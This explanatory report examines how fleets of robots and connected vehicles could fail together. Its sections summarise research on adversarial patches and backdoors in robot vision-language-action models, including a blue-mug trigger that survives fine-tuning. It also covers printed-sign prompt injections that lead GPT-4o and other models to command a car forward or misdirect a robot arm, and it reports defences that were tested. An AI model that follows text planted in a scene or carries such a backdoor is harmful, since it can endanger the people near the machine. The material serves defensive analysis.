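This worm also depended on a central point, Unitree's cloud service. Each robot had a different key, so the worm needed the service at every step, and Unitree could stop it from spreading in July without changing any robot. The company could not have stopped a worm based on the 2025 flaw that way, because every robot already contained the keys needed to attack the next one.

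Unitree handled the second disclosure much better than the first. It paid Laflamme $5,000 for the two findings, and he described working with the company as close to ideal. It had set up a security department in the second half of 2025. But in October 2026, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) recorded a critical flaw in newer Go2 firmware, of the same broad type as the one from 2025. Nobody is known to have exploited it.

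Other robot makers are not much better at fixing flaws. Modern Robotics describes a new public database of robot flaws that has confirmed evidence of a fix for only about half of its robot entries (127 of 255), compared with 90% for AI software.

### When a worm grows and when it dies out

If an attack comes through a company's fleet server, the company can end it by shutting the server down. A worm starts with one machine and needs no central point, so the company may have nothing to shut down.

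Its growth depends on two numbers. Let n be the number of vulnerable robots that a compromised robot meets before someone repairs it, and p the chance that it compromises each one. Then:

New compromises per compromised robot, R = n × p

If R is above 1, each compromised robot infects more than one other on average, and the outbreak can grow. If R is below 1, the worm dies out after infecting an average of 1/(1 − R) robots, including the first. Epidemiologists use the same threshold for infectious diseases.

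Suppose that p is 10%, because some attempts fail and some owners have turned off Bluetooth. A warehouse has 50 vulnerable robots that all come within range of each other. A city has ten, in scattered shops and laboratories, and each meets two others before someone repairs it. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the setting matters:

| | Warehouse | City |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vulnerable robots that each one meets | 49 | 2 |
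| R | 4.9 | 0.2 |
| Compromised after one round, on average | about 6 | 1.2 |
| Compromised after three rounds, on average | more than 40 | about 1.25 |
| Final number | usually all or nearly all 50 | usually just the first |

In each round, every newly compromised robot tries to compromise all the others it meets. At three minutes per attempt, a round in the warehouse would take about two and a half hours, so most of the robots would be compromised within a working day. The first robot has less than a 1% chance of failing with all 49 others. In the city, where it meets only two robots, it has an 81% chance of failing with both.

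Repairing half of the 50 warehouse robots would not stop the worm, because R would still be about 2.4. The owner would have to repair about 40 to bring R below 1. Fiat Chrysler took months to repair that large a share of its recalled vehicles, but a warehouse owner could act much faster because all the robots are in one building and someone can switch them off.

TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* reasonably objects that real spread depends on how owners configure and update their robots. Those habits affect n and p, so careful owners could keep R below 1 even for a wormable flaw. But R can be far above 1 in one building even when it is far below 1 in the country as a whole. A robot could also carry the worm between buildings if its owner lends it out, takes it to a trade fair or sends it to a repair workshop, where it might stand next to robots from many other customers. An attacker with a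 laptop could also start a new outbreak in each building they visit.

The main reason to expect a worm to stay among the Unitree robots in one building is Bluetooth's limited range. The Jeeps of 2015 could reach each other over Sprint's network, so a compromise could have spread to hundreds of thousands of them.

However, a worm and a server breach can overlap. In *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025), researchers ran an AI agent on a G1, and the agent mapped Unitree's cloud systems and prepared an attack on them. They did not take over Unitree's servers. But Hughes got into Tesla's server through his own car's connection, so a robot could plausibly provide a similar way in.

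### What a captured robot can do

The G1 is about four feet tall and weighs roughly 90 pounds. Laflamme warns that an attacker could disable its collision detection and other safety checks, and the robot could then do serious damage by running into a child or stepping on someone's foot. The attacker could also spy through its cameras and microphones.

*Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* (Qiao, 2025) describes a demonstration in which a Darknavy researcher hacked a Unitree humanoid. About a minute after he began his attack, the robot stopped responding to its controller. On his command, it rushed at a reporter, swinging its fist. Robots can also hurt people without being hacked. Another researcher told Qiao that an out-of-control robot had injured a colleague's foot, and that a four-legged robot had slammed into children at a Beijing robot conference in August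 2025.

A G1 has far less kinetic energy than a car, though. At an assumed brisk pace of two metres per second, it has about 80 joules. A two-tonne car at 30 mph has about 180,000 joules, more than 2,000 times as much. A robot could still kill someone by pushing them down a staircase or into machinery, and one holding a tool would be more dangerous than its weight suggests. But most people could get away from a hijacked G1 or switch it off, and one robot would be unlikely to injure more than a few people before someone stopped it.

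The number of robots is also small. Unitree sold 33,294 four-legged robots and 5,632 humanoids from 2023 to 2025, according to prospectus figures in China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026). The Darknavy team's figure of more than 50,000 G1s, which heise repeats, is therefore far too high.

Figures for 2026 conflict as well. TechNode (2026) reports that Unitree shipped about 5,900 humanoids in the first half of the year, out of 19,100 worldwide. Hu's *Chinese Robot Makers’ Profits Remain Under Pressure in First Half* gives 18,000 for the first seven months. Both could be right only if Unitree delivered about 12,000 in July. That would be three quarters of the roughly 16,000 that all makers shipped from July to September, according to Modern Robotics' *China's humanoid robot makers explained* (2026). The lower figure is more believable,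 and would bring Unitree's total humanoid sales to about 11,500 by mid-2026.

Most of these robots are not yet in places where they could hurt many people. A robotics engineer told Qiao that about 80% of Unitree's four-legged robots went to research, education and consumers in 2024. Humanoid Guide's *AgiBot overtakes Unitree in humanoid shipments before IPOs* reports that education, research and performances account for a substantial share of Unitree's humanoids. Some police and military forces also use the company's robots, according to BeyondMachines' *Command Injection vulnerabilities reported in Unitree Robots*.

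Performances may be the most worrying of these uses, because they can put several identical robots close to each other and to a crowd. The warehouse example is also becoming more realistic. Industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70% of humanoid shipments worldwide in the first half of 2026, compared with about 50% a year earlier. More robots in one workplace means a larger n, and these robots may also be larger and stronger than a G1.

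### Seven thousand vacuum cleaners

In February 2026, reports emerged that a software engineer, Sammy Azdoufal, had accidentally gained access to strangers' robot vacuums. He had used an AI coding assistant to write an app for driving his own DJI Romo with a PlayStation controller. When the app connected to DJI's servers, his credentials also gave him access to live camera feeds, microphones and home maps from nearly 7,000 other vacuums in 24 countries, according to Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums*.

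The fault was in a single cloud service, which checked that users had a valid login but not which devices they were allowed to reach (DroneXL, 2026). Unitree's cloud service had much the same flaw in how it handled its keys.

TechSpot gives a higher count, more than 10,000, probably because it includes other DJI devices. It also reports that Azdoufal could control strangers' vacuums as if they were his own, not just see through their cameras. DJI has since issued a fix, according to the OECD's *Security Flaw in DJI ROMO Robot Vacuums Exposes Thousands to Privacy Breach* (2026).

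Azdoufal could reach more machines in an afternoon, at any distance, than a Bluetooth worm is ever likely to reach in one building. But the machines were vacuum cleaners, which can exert almost no force. Someone might trip over one, and a few people might be badly hurt if an attacker started all 7,000 at once, but the harm to privacy would be far greater.

A similar flaw in Shark's robot vacuums may have exposed many more machines. A researcher known as tokay0 used credentials from one of his vacuums to take control of another. He then watched one region of the cloud service for 24 hours and counted about 674,000 vacuums that gave the kind of reply associated with the vulnerable feature. He did not try to control them. The maker, SharkNinja, fixed the flaw in its cloud service by 20 July 2026, so owners did not have to install anything.

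Unitree's older robot dog, the Go1, came with a hidden remote-access service. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reports that anyone who found the service's public web interface could see where the dogs were and watch live video from those online. If the owner had not changed the default password, an intruder could also take full control of the dog from anywhere, without a worm.

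## Robots and cars that share a learned model

A robot or car that runs a trained network acts on what its cameras see. Someone can therefore mislead it by changing the scene, without breaking into a server or sending a radio signal. If thousands of machines run the same network, the same scene could mislead any of them.

### Why copies make the same mistakes

A trained network is a fixed calculation, so two robots with the same weights get the same answer from the same image and instruction, apart from small rounding differences in their computers, which can occasionally matter. Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, repeated each test ten times because the AI services they used could answer identical requests differently.

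Robots at work never see exactly the same image, though, so a weakness threatens a fleet only if it persists when the light, distance and angle change. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested this by showing misleading signs to a drone that used the AI model GPT-4o to choose a rooftop for an emergency landing. Signs designed for one image succeeded 84% of the time on that image and 48% on new ones. Signs designed for several images succeeded 73% of the time on those images and 71% on new ones. An attacker can therefore target many machines with only a slightly lower success rate against each.

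Competing makers can share weights too. Training a vision-language-action model from scratch takes a lot of robot data, so a maker may start from a base model someone else has released and tune it on examples from its own robots. *Inject Once Survive Later* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that when OpenVLA, an open-source model, was tuned this way, the parts that process images and language changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that handle the robot's position and movements. If two makers tune the same base model, their robots could have different arms and jobs but process images with almost the same network, and an error in that network could appear in both.

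### A pattern that disrupts related models

In *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025), Lu, Yu and colleagues designed a patterned patch that covers about 5% of a robot's camera image. They used only OpenVLA to design it, then tried it on other models in simulation:

| Model | Tasks completed without the patch | With the patch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA, used to design the patch | 77% | under 1% |
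| A version of OpenVLA tuned on four sets of tasks together | 98% | 6% |
| Four versions of OpenVLA, each tuned on one set | 97% | 44% |
| π0, a model with a different design and training data | 92% | 86% |

A patch of random noise lowered OpenVLA's performance by only about five percentage points, so most of the adversarial patch's damage came from its pattern, not from blocking part of the view. The adversarial patch did much less harm to π0 than to OpenVLA's relatives. On this evidence, a maker would protect its robots better by choosing a different base model than by fine-tuning the same one differently.

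Lu and colleagues tested the patch on a real robot, trying three tasks three times each, but did not test any defence. The robot failed every time, though nine trials are too few to estimate a failure rate. The patch makes a robot fail at its task but doesn't let the attacker choose what it does instead.

### A backdoor that survives tuning

A backdoor is hidden behaviour planted in a model during training that appears only in response to a particular trigger. Tuning tends to erase it, which used to give some reassurance to makers who download a base model. Zhou and colleagues kept theirs from being erased by planting it in the parts of the model that tuning barely changes. Their trigger was an ordinary object, such as a blue mug.

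Researchers tested a backdoor in three models (OpenVLA, π0.5 and SpatialVLA) in simulation, after tuning the models on clean data. The poisoned OpenVLA completed 95% of its tasks without the trigger in view and 3% with it. A normal OpenVLA completed about 95% with or without the trigger. The poisoned π0.5 completed 91% without the trigger and 8% with it. An earlier type of backdoor mostly faded during the same tuning.

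On a real robot arm, the poisoned model completed 28% of its tasks without the trigger and 5% with it. The trigger had a clear effect, but the arm performed poorly even with an unpoisoned model, which completed only 29%. The tests also counted failures at tasks such as knocking over a bottle, which are mostly a nuisance. It is less certain that the same method could reliably produce a dangerous movement.

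In tests, compressing the camera images, adding noise to them, or resetting up to a fifth of the model's parts did little to stop the attack. Its score was 95% without a defence and never fell below 87% with any of the three. A maker's ordinary tests would probably miss the backdoor as well, because the robot works normally until it sees the trigger. A well-guarded signing key wouldn't help either, because the maker would unknowingly sign the poisoned model.

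### Text that a model takes for an instruction

Models that can read text in images may also follow it as an instruction. Burbano and colleagues placed an obstacle in front of a small robot car, so the right command was to stop. Given pictures from the car's camera, GPT-4o wrongly gave the command to proceed 4% of the time. With a misleading printed sign in view, that rose to between 88% and 93%. For InternVL, a smaller open model, the rate rose from 17% to between 42% and 54%. In one case, GPT-4o's response noted that the car could hit something if it moved forward, then cited the sign as a reason to think it was safe. Burbano and colleagues proposed defences but did not test them.

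Samarakoon and colleagues did test some. They photographed a table where a robot arm was supposed to sort fruit and vegetables into baskets, with a printed note in the scene, and asked three models what the arm should do. No arm moved. A friendly note with no instruction never misled any of the models. The misleading notes worked this often:

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
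| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 27% | 29% | 5% |
| Telling the model to ignore text in the scene | 7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Asking the same model to check the plan | 4% | 3% | 0% |
| Hiding all text before the model sees the image | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The models shared some weaknesses but not others. One note, worded as an operator's order, succeeded in an average of 80% of trials across all three models. Another misled Gemini every time under two of the three commands tested but never misled GPT-4o or Qwen. Replacing Gemini with either of the other models would have stopped the second note but not the first.

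Robots may have to read medicine labels and cars have to read road signs, so hiding all text from them is not a complete solution. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes a driving model that followed a billboard's instruction to turn right and also drove past a genuine "Road Closed" sign. The paper's defence compares text with the rest of the scene. With this defence, the model stopped for the closure, and in a drone test the defence rejected misleading text about where to land. Cars need this sort of defence, although a few worked cases are weak evidence of how reliable it is.

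GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may resist such signs better. None of these experiments used a commercial robotaxi's software. They show that the weakness exists in models of this type, but give little evidence of how common it is on the road.

### What the theory of monoculture adds

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) defines algorithmic monoculture as a state in which "many decision-makers all rely on the same algorithm". The term comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a region's crop if every farmer plants the same variety, so the usual worry is about rare shocks. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that monoculture can also do harm in normal conditions.

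In their model, two firms take turns, in random order, to hire one candidate each. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The theorem requires two conditions. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first choice on either list must be better on average than the second. Second, a firm that chooses after its rival must do better when the rival's ranking is less accurate. Under these conditions, there is always some level of algorithm accuracy at which each firm does best to use the algorithm, even though the two would hire better people overall if both ranked for themselves.

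A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose two firms are hiring from many applicants, only one of whom is suitable. A firm's own ranking puts that person first 60% of the time, and the algorithm puts them first 80% of the time. Otherwise, the ranking places them too low to be hired. If both firms use the algorithm, there is an 80% chance that one of them hires the right person. If both do their own ranking, the chance is 84%, because the second firm has a 60% chance of finding the person if the first one misses them. But neither firm wants to give up the algorithm, because a firm whose rival uses it has a 40% chance of hiring the right person if it uses the algorithm too, and only 36% if it does its own ranking.

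Robots do not compete for one good candidate, so the theorem does not imply that a fleet with one accurate model does worse on average. Even for hiring, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the loss and concludes that the risk to overall welfare does not seem grave in the kind of market it studies. The lesson that carries over to robots is that an independent second opinion can be worth more than a more accurate one that repeats the first opinion's mistakes.

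Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) widened the definition in *Picking on the Same Person* to include systems that are merely similar because they share training data or a base model. They divided how often every system fails the same person by how often that would happen if the failures were unrelated. If three systems each fail 10% of people, all three would fail one person in 1,000 by chance. If they all fail one in 100, the ratio is 10.

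Sharing training data generally raised the score, while sharing a base model had mixed effects. Image models trained from scratch on one narrow dataset failed the same people more often than models tuned from a common base, perhaps because the base had learned from much broader data. Tuning the whole model also produced fewer shared failures than adding a simple classifier to an unchanged base. A common base model might therefore reduce ordinary shared errors among robots, though these experiments used faces, text and financial records. This would be little protection against the backdoor that Zhou and colleagues designed to survive tuning.

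Models with no common base can also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. The more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) cautions that the amount of monoculture one finds depends on what one expects from independent models, since some questions are hard for everyone. The cause of shared errors matters more for assigning blame than for safety, because two cars that fail together still block the same road even if the situation was hard for any model.

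Exact copies of a model make more strongly correlated errors, with a correlation of about 0.68 in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026). By the same formula as for a fleet's failures, ten copies are equivalent to 10/(1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4, independent forecasters.

### Several versions in parallel

N-version programming is an old defense against shared software faults. Separate teams write versions of a program from the same specification, the versions run in parallel, and the system uses the majority's output. If each of three versions fails on one in 1,000 inputs and the failures are independent, at least two will fail on the same input only about three times in a million.

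*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests before it was run on a million more. Six versions never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more versions failed on the same test 1,255 times. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

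Some programmers made the same mistake without discussing the work. Four, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases. Knight and Leveson pointed out that they had studied one small program, and that several versions might still be more reliable than one.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI programmers and supports both halves of that conclusion. It gave the same specification to coding agents built on 23 models, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the first tests. These programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. Voting still reduced failures, from 387 for the average program to 131 for the average group of three, and about two thirds of the groups never failed.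 If the failures had been independent, though, groups of three would have averaged less than one failure.

A company also cannot prove by testing that its versions are independent enough. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that statistical tests cannot establish the very low failure rates that life-critical systems need, whether a system has one version or several.

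Voting also works better for calculations with one right answer than for driving. One policy might pass a parked lorry while another waits behind it, and both could be safe. An alternative is to run two versions and treat a serious disagreement as a warning. Knight and Leveson describe two early systems that did this. On the Airbus A310, the control system for the slats and flaps disconnected itself if its two programs disagreed, and the crew could land without it. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement turned the signals red.

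A train can stop safely at a red signal because the railway keeps other trains away. Robotaxis that stopped in their lanes whenever their two policies gave different outputs could block a road together, as the cars in Wuhan did. Using two policies therefore works best if the car can also pull over when their outputs differ.

### Getting one trigger in front of many machines

The best argument that these attacks stay local is that an attacker has to put the trigger where the machines are. If 20,000 vehicles a day pass a misleading sign and 2% are robotaxis, about 17 robotaxis would pass it each hour. If the company needs an hour to notice the problem and close the road to its cars, the attacker would need about 60 such signs to reach 1,000 robotaxis. A backdoor's trigger must also be rare enough to stay out of the maker's tests, yet appear in front of many machines on the same day. Robots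 in one warehouse are more exposed because they all work in the same place.

This limits deliberate attacks more than accidents, since no attacker had to place the water or the traffic cones that misled Waymo's cars.

Separate safety controllers offer another layer of protection. A simple program that measures the distance to the nearest obstacle could have stopped the small robot car in the *CHAI* experiment, regardless of what GPT-4o had read on the sign. Such a program is easier to test than a trained network, and misleading text does not affect it. But it needs its own sensors or processing. During Tesla's faulty update of October 2021, the emergency braking relied on the same disturbed networks as the rest of the system, so it added false alarms instead of protection. A distance check also cannot detect that a car is turning into a closed road with nothing in the way.

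Using different models across a fleet can also increase the number of ordinary failures. Suppose a company can afford to develop either one model that has a serious failure every 10 million miles or two models that each have one every 5 million miles. Splitting the fleet evenly between the two models would halve the number of cars that one trigger could affect, but it would double the number of ordinary failures. For a single company, one well-tested model with a simple independent safety controller is probably the better choice.

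Diversity is cheaper between companies than within one, because each company develops its own system anyway. The benefit disappears if they all tune the same base model, and customers and city officials couldn't tell from the outside. A regulator could at least ask each maker which base model it started from.

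## Remote access held by foreign makers: Norway's bus test and the US vehicle rule

Hughes and later researchers had to break into carmakers' systems before they could command strangers' cars. A maker already has this access because it lawfully runs the fleet server and holds the signing key. If its government can order it to use them, the government can reach every machine too. Norway and the United States have both looked into this risk in Chinese vehicles and responded very differently.

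### Two buses inside a mountain

In 2025, Ruter, which runs public transport in Oslo and the surrounding county of Akershus, tested a new electric bus from the Chinese maker Yutong and a three-year-old electric bus from the Dutch maker VDL. The "Lion Cage" test took place at Franzefoss in Sandvika, according to Bus-News. Fortune (2025) reports that the testers drove the buses into underground mines to block outside signals, which presumably made it easier to see what each bus tried to send and receive.

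Yutong can remotely update its bus's software and run diagnostics. The connection uses a Romanian SIM card and reaches the system that controls the battery and power supply. Yutong could therefore, in theory, stop the bus or make it unusable, according to Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses*. Ruter does not report any remote access to the steering, and it found that the cameras were not connected to the internet, so they could not send pictures. ScandAsia points out that Yutong has its access legitimately, for maintenance, and not through a secret back door.

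The VDL bus could not receive over-the-air updates, so the test included no European bus that could. This makes the test weaker evidence about Chinese buses in particular than it may seem. The VDL bus was also three years older than the Chinese one, and a new European bus might well give its maker the same access.

Yutong replied that nobody can manipulate its buses' steering, braking or acceleration through a software connection, EVMagz reports. Yutong also said that it sends updates only with the operator's explicit approval, and that they affect only comfort, interface and diagnostic functions, according to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*.

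Both companies could be right about the steering and brakes, since cutting a bus's power does not require control of either. But Ruter's finding of remote access to the power supply is hard to reconcile with Yutong's claim that updates affect only comfort, interface and diagnostics. Ruter's finding deserves more weight because Ruter tested the bus and Yutong has a commercial interest in the answer. However, Ruter does not report that it ever stopped the bus by cutting its power remotely.

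Yutong's point about approval could matter more. Yutong cannot update a bus on its own if the bus itself rejects updates that the operator has not approved, but if Yutong's server does the checking, the operator has to trust Yutong. Tesla's speed limit on remote driving raises the same question of whether the vehicle or the company's server enforces it.

### A firewall instead of a ban

Ruter decided to control the buses' connection. The Yutong bus is easy to isolate because its systems are only loosely integrated and its critical functions have a single route to the outside world. Ruter can also delay incoming signals and examine an update before it reaches the bus. Ruter is developing firewalls, setting stricter security requirements for future purchases and working with the authorities on national rules.

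*Norway stages European ‘Cyberbus-Gate’*, a sceptical article in the German trade publication Nahverkehrspraxis, objects to the publicity around the test. Ruter let the newspaper Aftenposten follow the test and reported the results to the transport ministry at the same time. The complaint is fair, but it does not affect what the testers found.

Within days, Denmark's largest public transport company, Movia, was looking for ways to close the security gap in its 469 Chinese electric buses, 262 of them from Yutong, the Guardian reported. The Danish civil protection agency knew of no case in which anyone had switched off an electric bus remotely, but it warned that the buses' internet connections and sensors could be used to disrupt services. Movia's operations chief said the problem was not specific to Chinese buses, because many other vehicles contain Chinese electronics.

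A firewall works whatever country the maker comes from, and it also helps against outsiders who get hold of the maker's access. Ruter reports that experts found weaknesses in a Chinese update platform that Yutong uses, and that its provider has since fixed them.

Inspecting what the maker sends to the buses gives less protection against a careful maker. Ruter's staff could easily miss a delayed attack hidden in a large package of compiled software. They would be more likely to catch a simple shutdown command, but they would have to recognise it and block it in time.

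The method also suits a city bus better than a robotaxi, because a bus with a driver can run its route without a mobile connection. A robotaxi's operator could filter the connection but could not do without it for long.

### What the US rule bars

When the US government opened its inquiry in February 2024, President Biden (2024) warned that connected vehicles from China "could be remotely accessed or disabled". The Commerce Department finished its rule in January 2025. It applies to technology from companies that China or Russia owns, controls or can direct. The main prohibitions are listed in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Finalizes Rule to Secure Connected Vehicle Supply Chains* (2025):

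- From model year 2027, nobody may import or sell cars with Chinese or Russian software for automated driving or for communication with the outside world.
- From model year 2030, nobody may import Chinese or Russian communication hardware, such as mobile, satellite, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth modules, or cars that contain it. For parts without a model year, the ban starts on 1 January 2029.
- From model year 2027, makers with close enough ties to either country may not sell new connected cars in the United States, even if they build them there.

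Importers and carmakers must certify each year that they comply, and they can apply for permission to make an exception.

The rule focuses on the equipment through which a car communicates and does not bar sensors, although the bureau saw a security risk in Chinese lidar (sensors that measure distance with laser light). The bureau also considered battery management systems, which are close to what Yutong could reach in Norway, but left them out. Leaving them out matters less than it seems, because a command from abroad has to come through the communication equipment first.

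### The bureau's reasoning about many cars at once

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025) argues first from Chinese security laws rather than from flaws in particular cars. These laws can compel a company to help the state, wherever the company operates, and often forbid it to disclose the request. Companies must report software flaws to the Chinese authorities before fixing them, which gives the state a stock of weaknesses it could use. Russia has similar powers over its companies. The bureau adds that Chinese hackers have already placed malicious software in US infrastructure networks, apparently for later use.

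Communication systems and automated driving systems are linked to the steering, brakes and ignition, so an adversary with access to them could disable a car while it is moving. The bureau writes that if several cars had problems "simultaneously", they could "effectively block critical transportation arteries". The cars could also crash into bridges, tunnels or power equipment. The bureau thinks the danger would be greatest if an adversary targeted fleets that serve water, energy and other essential services.

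The bureau is thus one of the few authorities to treat simultaneous failure as a danger in its own right. The UN's cybersecurity regulation does not require makers to measure that danger. When the bureau discusses the consequences, however, it does not estimate how many cars would have to stop or how many people might be hurt.

Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, asked people to imagine 3 million Chinese vehicles on American roads when "Beijing can turn them off at the same time", a remark quoted by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. On another occasion she spoke of a "couple million cars" and said this would "theoretically" be the most catastrophic outcome, according to Asia Financial.

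Three million cars would be about 1% of the vehicles in the United States. If they were spread evenly through traffic, about one car per mile would stop on a busy motorway with 90 vehicles per mile in one direction. This share is far below the one that slowed traffic substantially in the simulation by Vivek and colleagues, so other drivers would still get past most of the stopped cars. But if a tenth of the 3 million were on the road, 300,000 cars would stop in traffic, far more than tow trucks could clear in a day. Some cities would also have many more of these cars than others.

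The example was also hypothetical because high tariffs had kept nearly all Chinese brands out of the United States. The rule was therefore meant to prevent such a fleet from forming.

### Trucks, buses and robots in late 2026

The software ban now affects cars on sale, including those from American companies. AsiaOne's *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses* (2026) reports that Ford asked for permission to keep importing the Lincoln Nautilus, which it builds in China and had sold in the United States for years. InsideEVs reports that the government let Volvo keep selling cars but turned down Polestar, although both have ties to the Chinese carmaker Geely.

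The rule is much narrower than the bureau's reasoning:

| Machine | Position under the US rule in late 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Cars and other passenger vehicles under 10,001 pounds | software ban in force from model year 2027; hardware ban from model year 2030 |
| Heavy trucks and buses | not covered; a separate measure has been on hold since early 2026 |
| Humanoids, robot dogs and delivery robots | not covered |

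The bureau left out trucks and buses because their supply chains are complicated, although it called the threat from them acute. It promised a separate rule "in the near future". The president of the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents truck drivers, replied that a grave threat "should not be put on the back burner" (quoted by Land Line).

In February 2026, Reuters reported that the Trump administration had shelved several measures against Chinese technology ahead of a summit with President Xi Jinping, according to Semafor's *Trump administration holds off on China tech curbs* (2026). The Standard's *Trump pauses China tech bans ahead of Xi summit* reports, citing unnamed sources, that one of them would have barred sales of Chinese electric trucks and buses. The administration does not seem to have revived that measure since, so the US rule would not apply to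 a bus like the one Ruter tested.

The rule doesn't cover robots because it applies to vehicles made for public roads. A Unitree humanoid gets updates from a company subject to the same Chinese laws, but the bureau does not appear to have extended the rule to such machines. For now, this gap matters less than the one for trucks, because few of these robots work near crowds and each can do much less harm than a truck.

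Congress may soon go further on cars. In early December 2026, four members from both parties announced a deal on the Connected Vehicle Security Act. The latest House text also covers Iran and North Korea, and would apply to vehicles and software from 2027 and to hardware from 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Teamsters Endorse Connected-Vehicle Security Bill With House Review Possible* (2026). The ban would last 15 years, and the Commerce Department could extend it five years at a time, according to Stumpf's *America Is Getting Closer To Banning Chinese Cars Until At Least 2042*. A House vote, which needs a two-thirds majority, was due the following week. Neither chamber had passed the bill by 4 December, according to IANS's *US lawmakers reach deal to ban Chinese-linked vehicles* (2026).

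China, by contrast, will require new cars with driver assistance to support remote management and continuous safety monitoring (Kong, 2026, *China to make car connectivity mandatory as US moves to tighten ban*). Remote management could help a maker contain a fault quickly, but it would also give every maker the kind of access that worries Norway and the United States.

### Stolen harvesters and stranded Porsches

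In the spring of 2022, Russian troops took 27 farm machines worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealer in Melitopol, an occupied city in Ukraine, and moved some of them more than 700 miles to Chechnya. CNN reported that the thieves could not start the combine harvesters because someone had locked them remotely. Satellite trackers also showed the machines' locations.

CNN relied on an unnamed source, and it is unclear whether the maker or the dealer sent the command. If the report is right, someone on one side of a war switched off machines held by the other side, hundreds of miles away, without breaking into anything. Few people would object to the command, since it stopped thieves from using stolen property. The lock may not have been permanent, because the thieves had apparently found people in Russia to try to bypass it.

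The second case is harder to interpret. In late 2025, hundreds of Porsches in Russia reportedly shut down or would not start. The Russian dealer group Rolf linked the problem to the cars' factory-fitted alarms, which had lost their satellite connection. The alarms can block the engine if they detect a possible theft. Some owners restarted their cars by resetting or disabling the alarm, or by disconnecting the battery for several hours.

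A representative of Rolf thought someone might have caused the failure deliberately, but no public evidence supports this. Porsche had stopped delivering cars to Russia in 2022, so a lapsed service or neglected equipment could explain the failure, as could interference with satellite signals. If the alarm treats a lost connection as a sign of theft, the loss of a shared service is enough to immobilise the cars without anyone sending a command, as it apparently was in Wuhan.

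A state that wanted to disable cars abroad might prefer a method that looks like an ordinary service outage, because the victims would spend days arguing about whether it was an attack.

### A clean record and a crisis

No carmaker is publicly known to have disabled its customers' cars as a hostile act. One commenter on the proposed US rule called the threats hypothetical and argued that Chinese and Russian companies have good reasons to avoid a conflict. Bureau of Industry and Security officials accepted that many of the risks lie in the future, but replied that the strategic benefit of an attack might outweigh the harm to the attacker.

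In peacetime, a maker that switched off foreign buses would probably lose most of its export business, which is a powerful reason not to do it. In a war over Taiwan, for example, sanctions might already have ended that business, leaving the maker much less to lose. The commercial deterrent would be weakest when an enemy would gain most from blocking a road near a port or an air base. The makers' good record comes entirely from normal conditions, so it is poor evidence of how they would act in a crisis.

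A maker could also use this access with little warning. An invasion force takes months to build up and satellites can see it, but a maker needs only minutes to send a command to every vehicle it has sold, through a channel it uses every week.

Other deterrents would remain even in a crisis. Disabling thousands of cars on American roads would be an attack on civilians, and the United States could retaliate. Tesla has sold well over a million cars in China, so China is exposed to the same threat. A government might also prefer to attack the power grid or the phone network, which would affect far more people. These are reasons to think an attack on cars is unlikely, but it is possible, and nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability.

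The American rule's supporters also have economic motives. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles* (2026), John Moolenaar, one of the bill's sponsors, calls Chinese cars "rolling data collection devices" and warns that they would "undercut our market", but he does not mention the danger of cars all stopping at once. Stumpf notes that Chinese brands had 14.6% of the European market in September, and that a ban would shield American carmakers from some of the world's strongest competition. Not all of the opposition comes from doubts about the security risk. Li (2026) reports in *US senators clash over scope of Chinese connected-vehicle ban* that Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the commerce committee, wanted substantial changes to the bill's scope.

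A protectionist motive does not make the risk smaller, but the US government's choices suggest that it weighs the risk against other aims. A hijacked truck can do more damage than a hijacked car, yet the government acted on cars, where American companies face many cheap competitors, and shelved the measure on trucks and buses before a summit.

Domestic makers hold the same power over their vehicles, and a ban on foreign technology does not reduce it. To Norway, Tesla is also a foreign maker that can send new software to its vehicles. The maker's nationality does matter to Americans, because their courts and regulators can punish an American company and a rival state cannot easily compel it. So the ban removes only one of the routes to a fleet-wide hijacking.

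The ban and Ruter's firewall also have different weaknesses. A firewall protects a vehicle only if the testers found every route out of it, and they might miss a second radio hidden in a component. A ban on the hardware does not depend on finding that radio, but it does nothing about vehicles already on the road. The US software rule exempts cars from before model year 2027, and many of those will be in use well into the 2040s.

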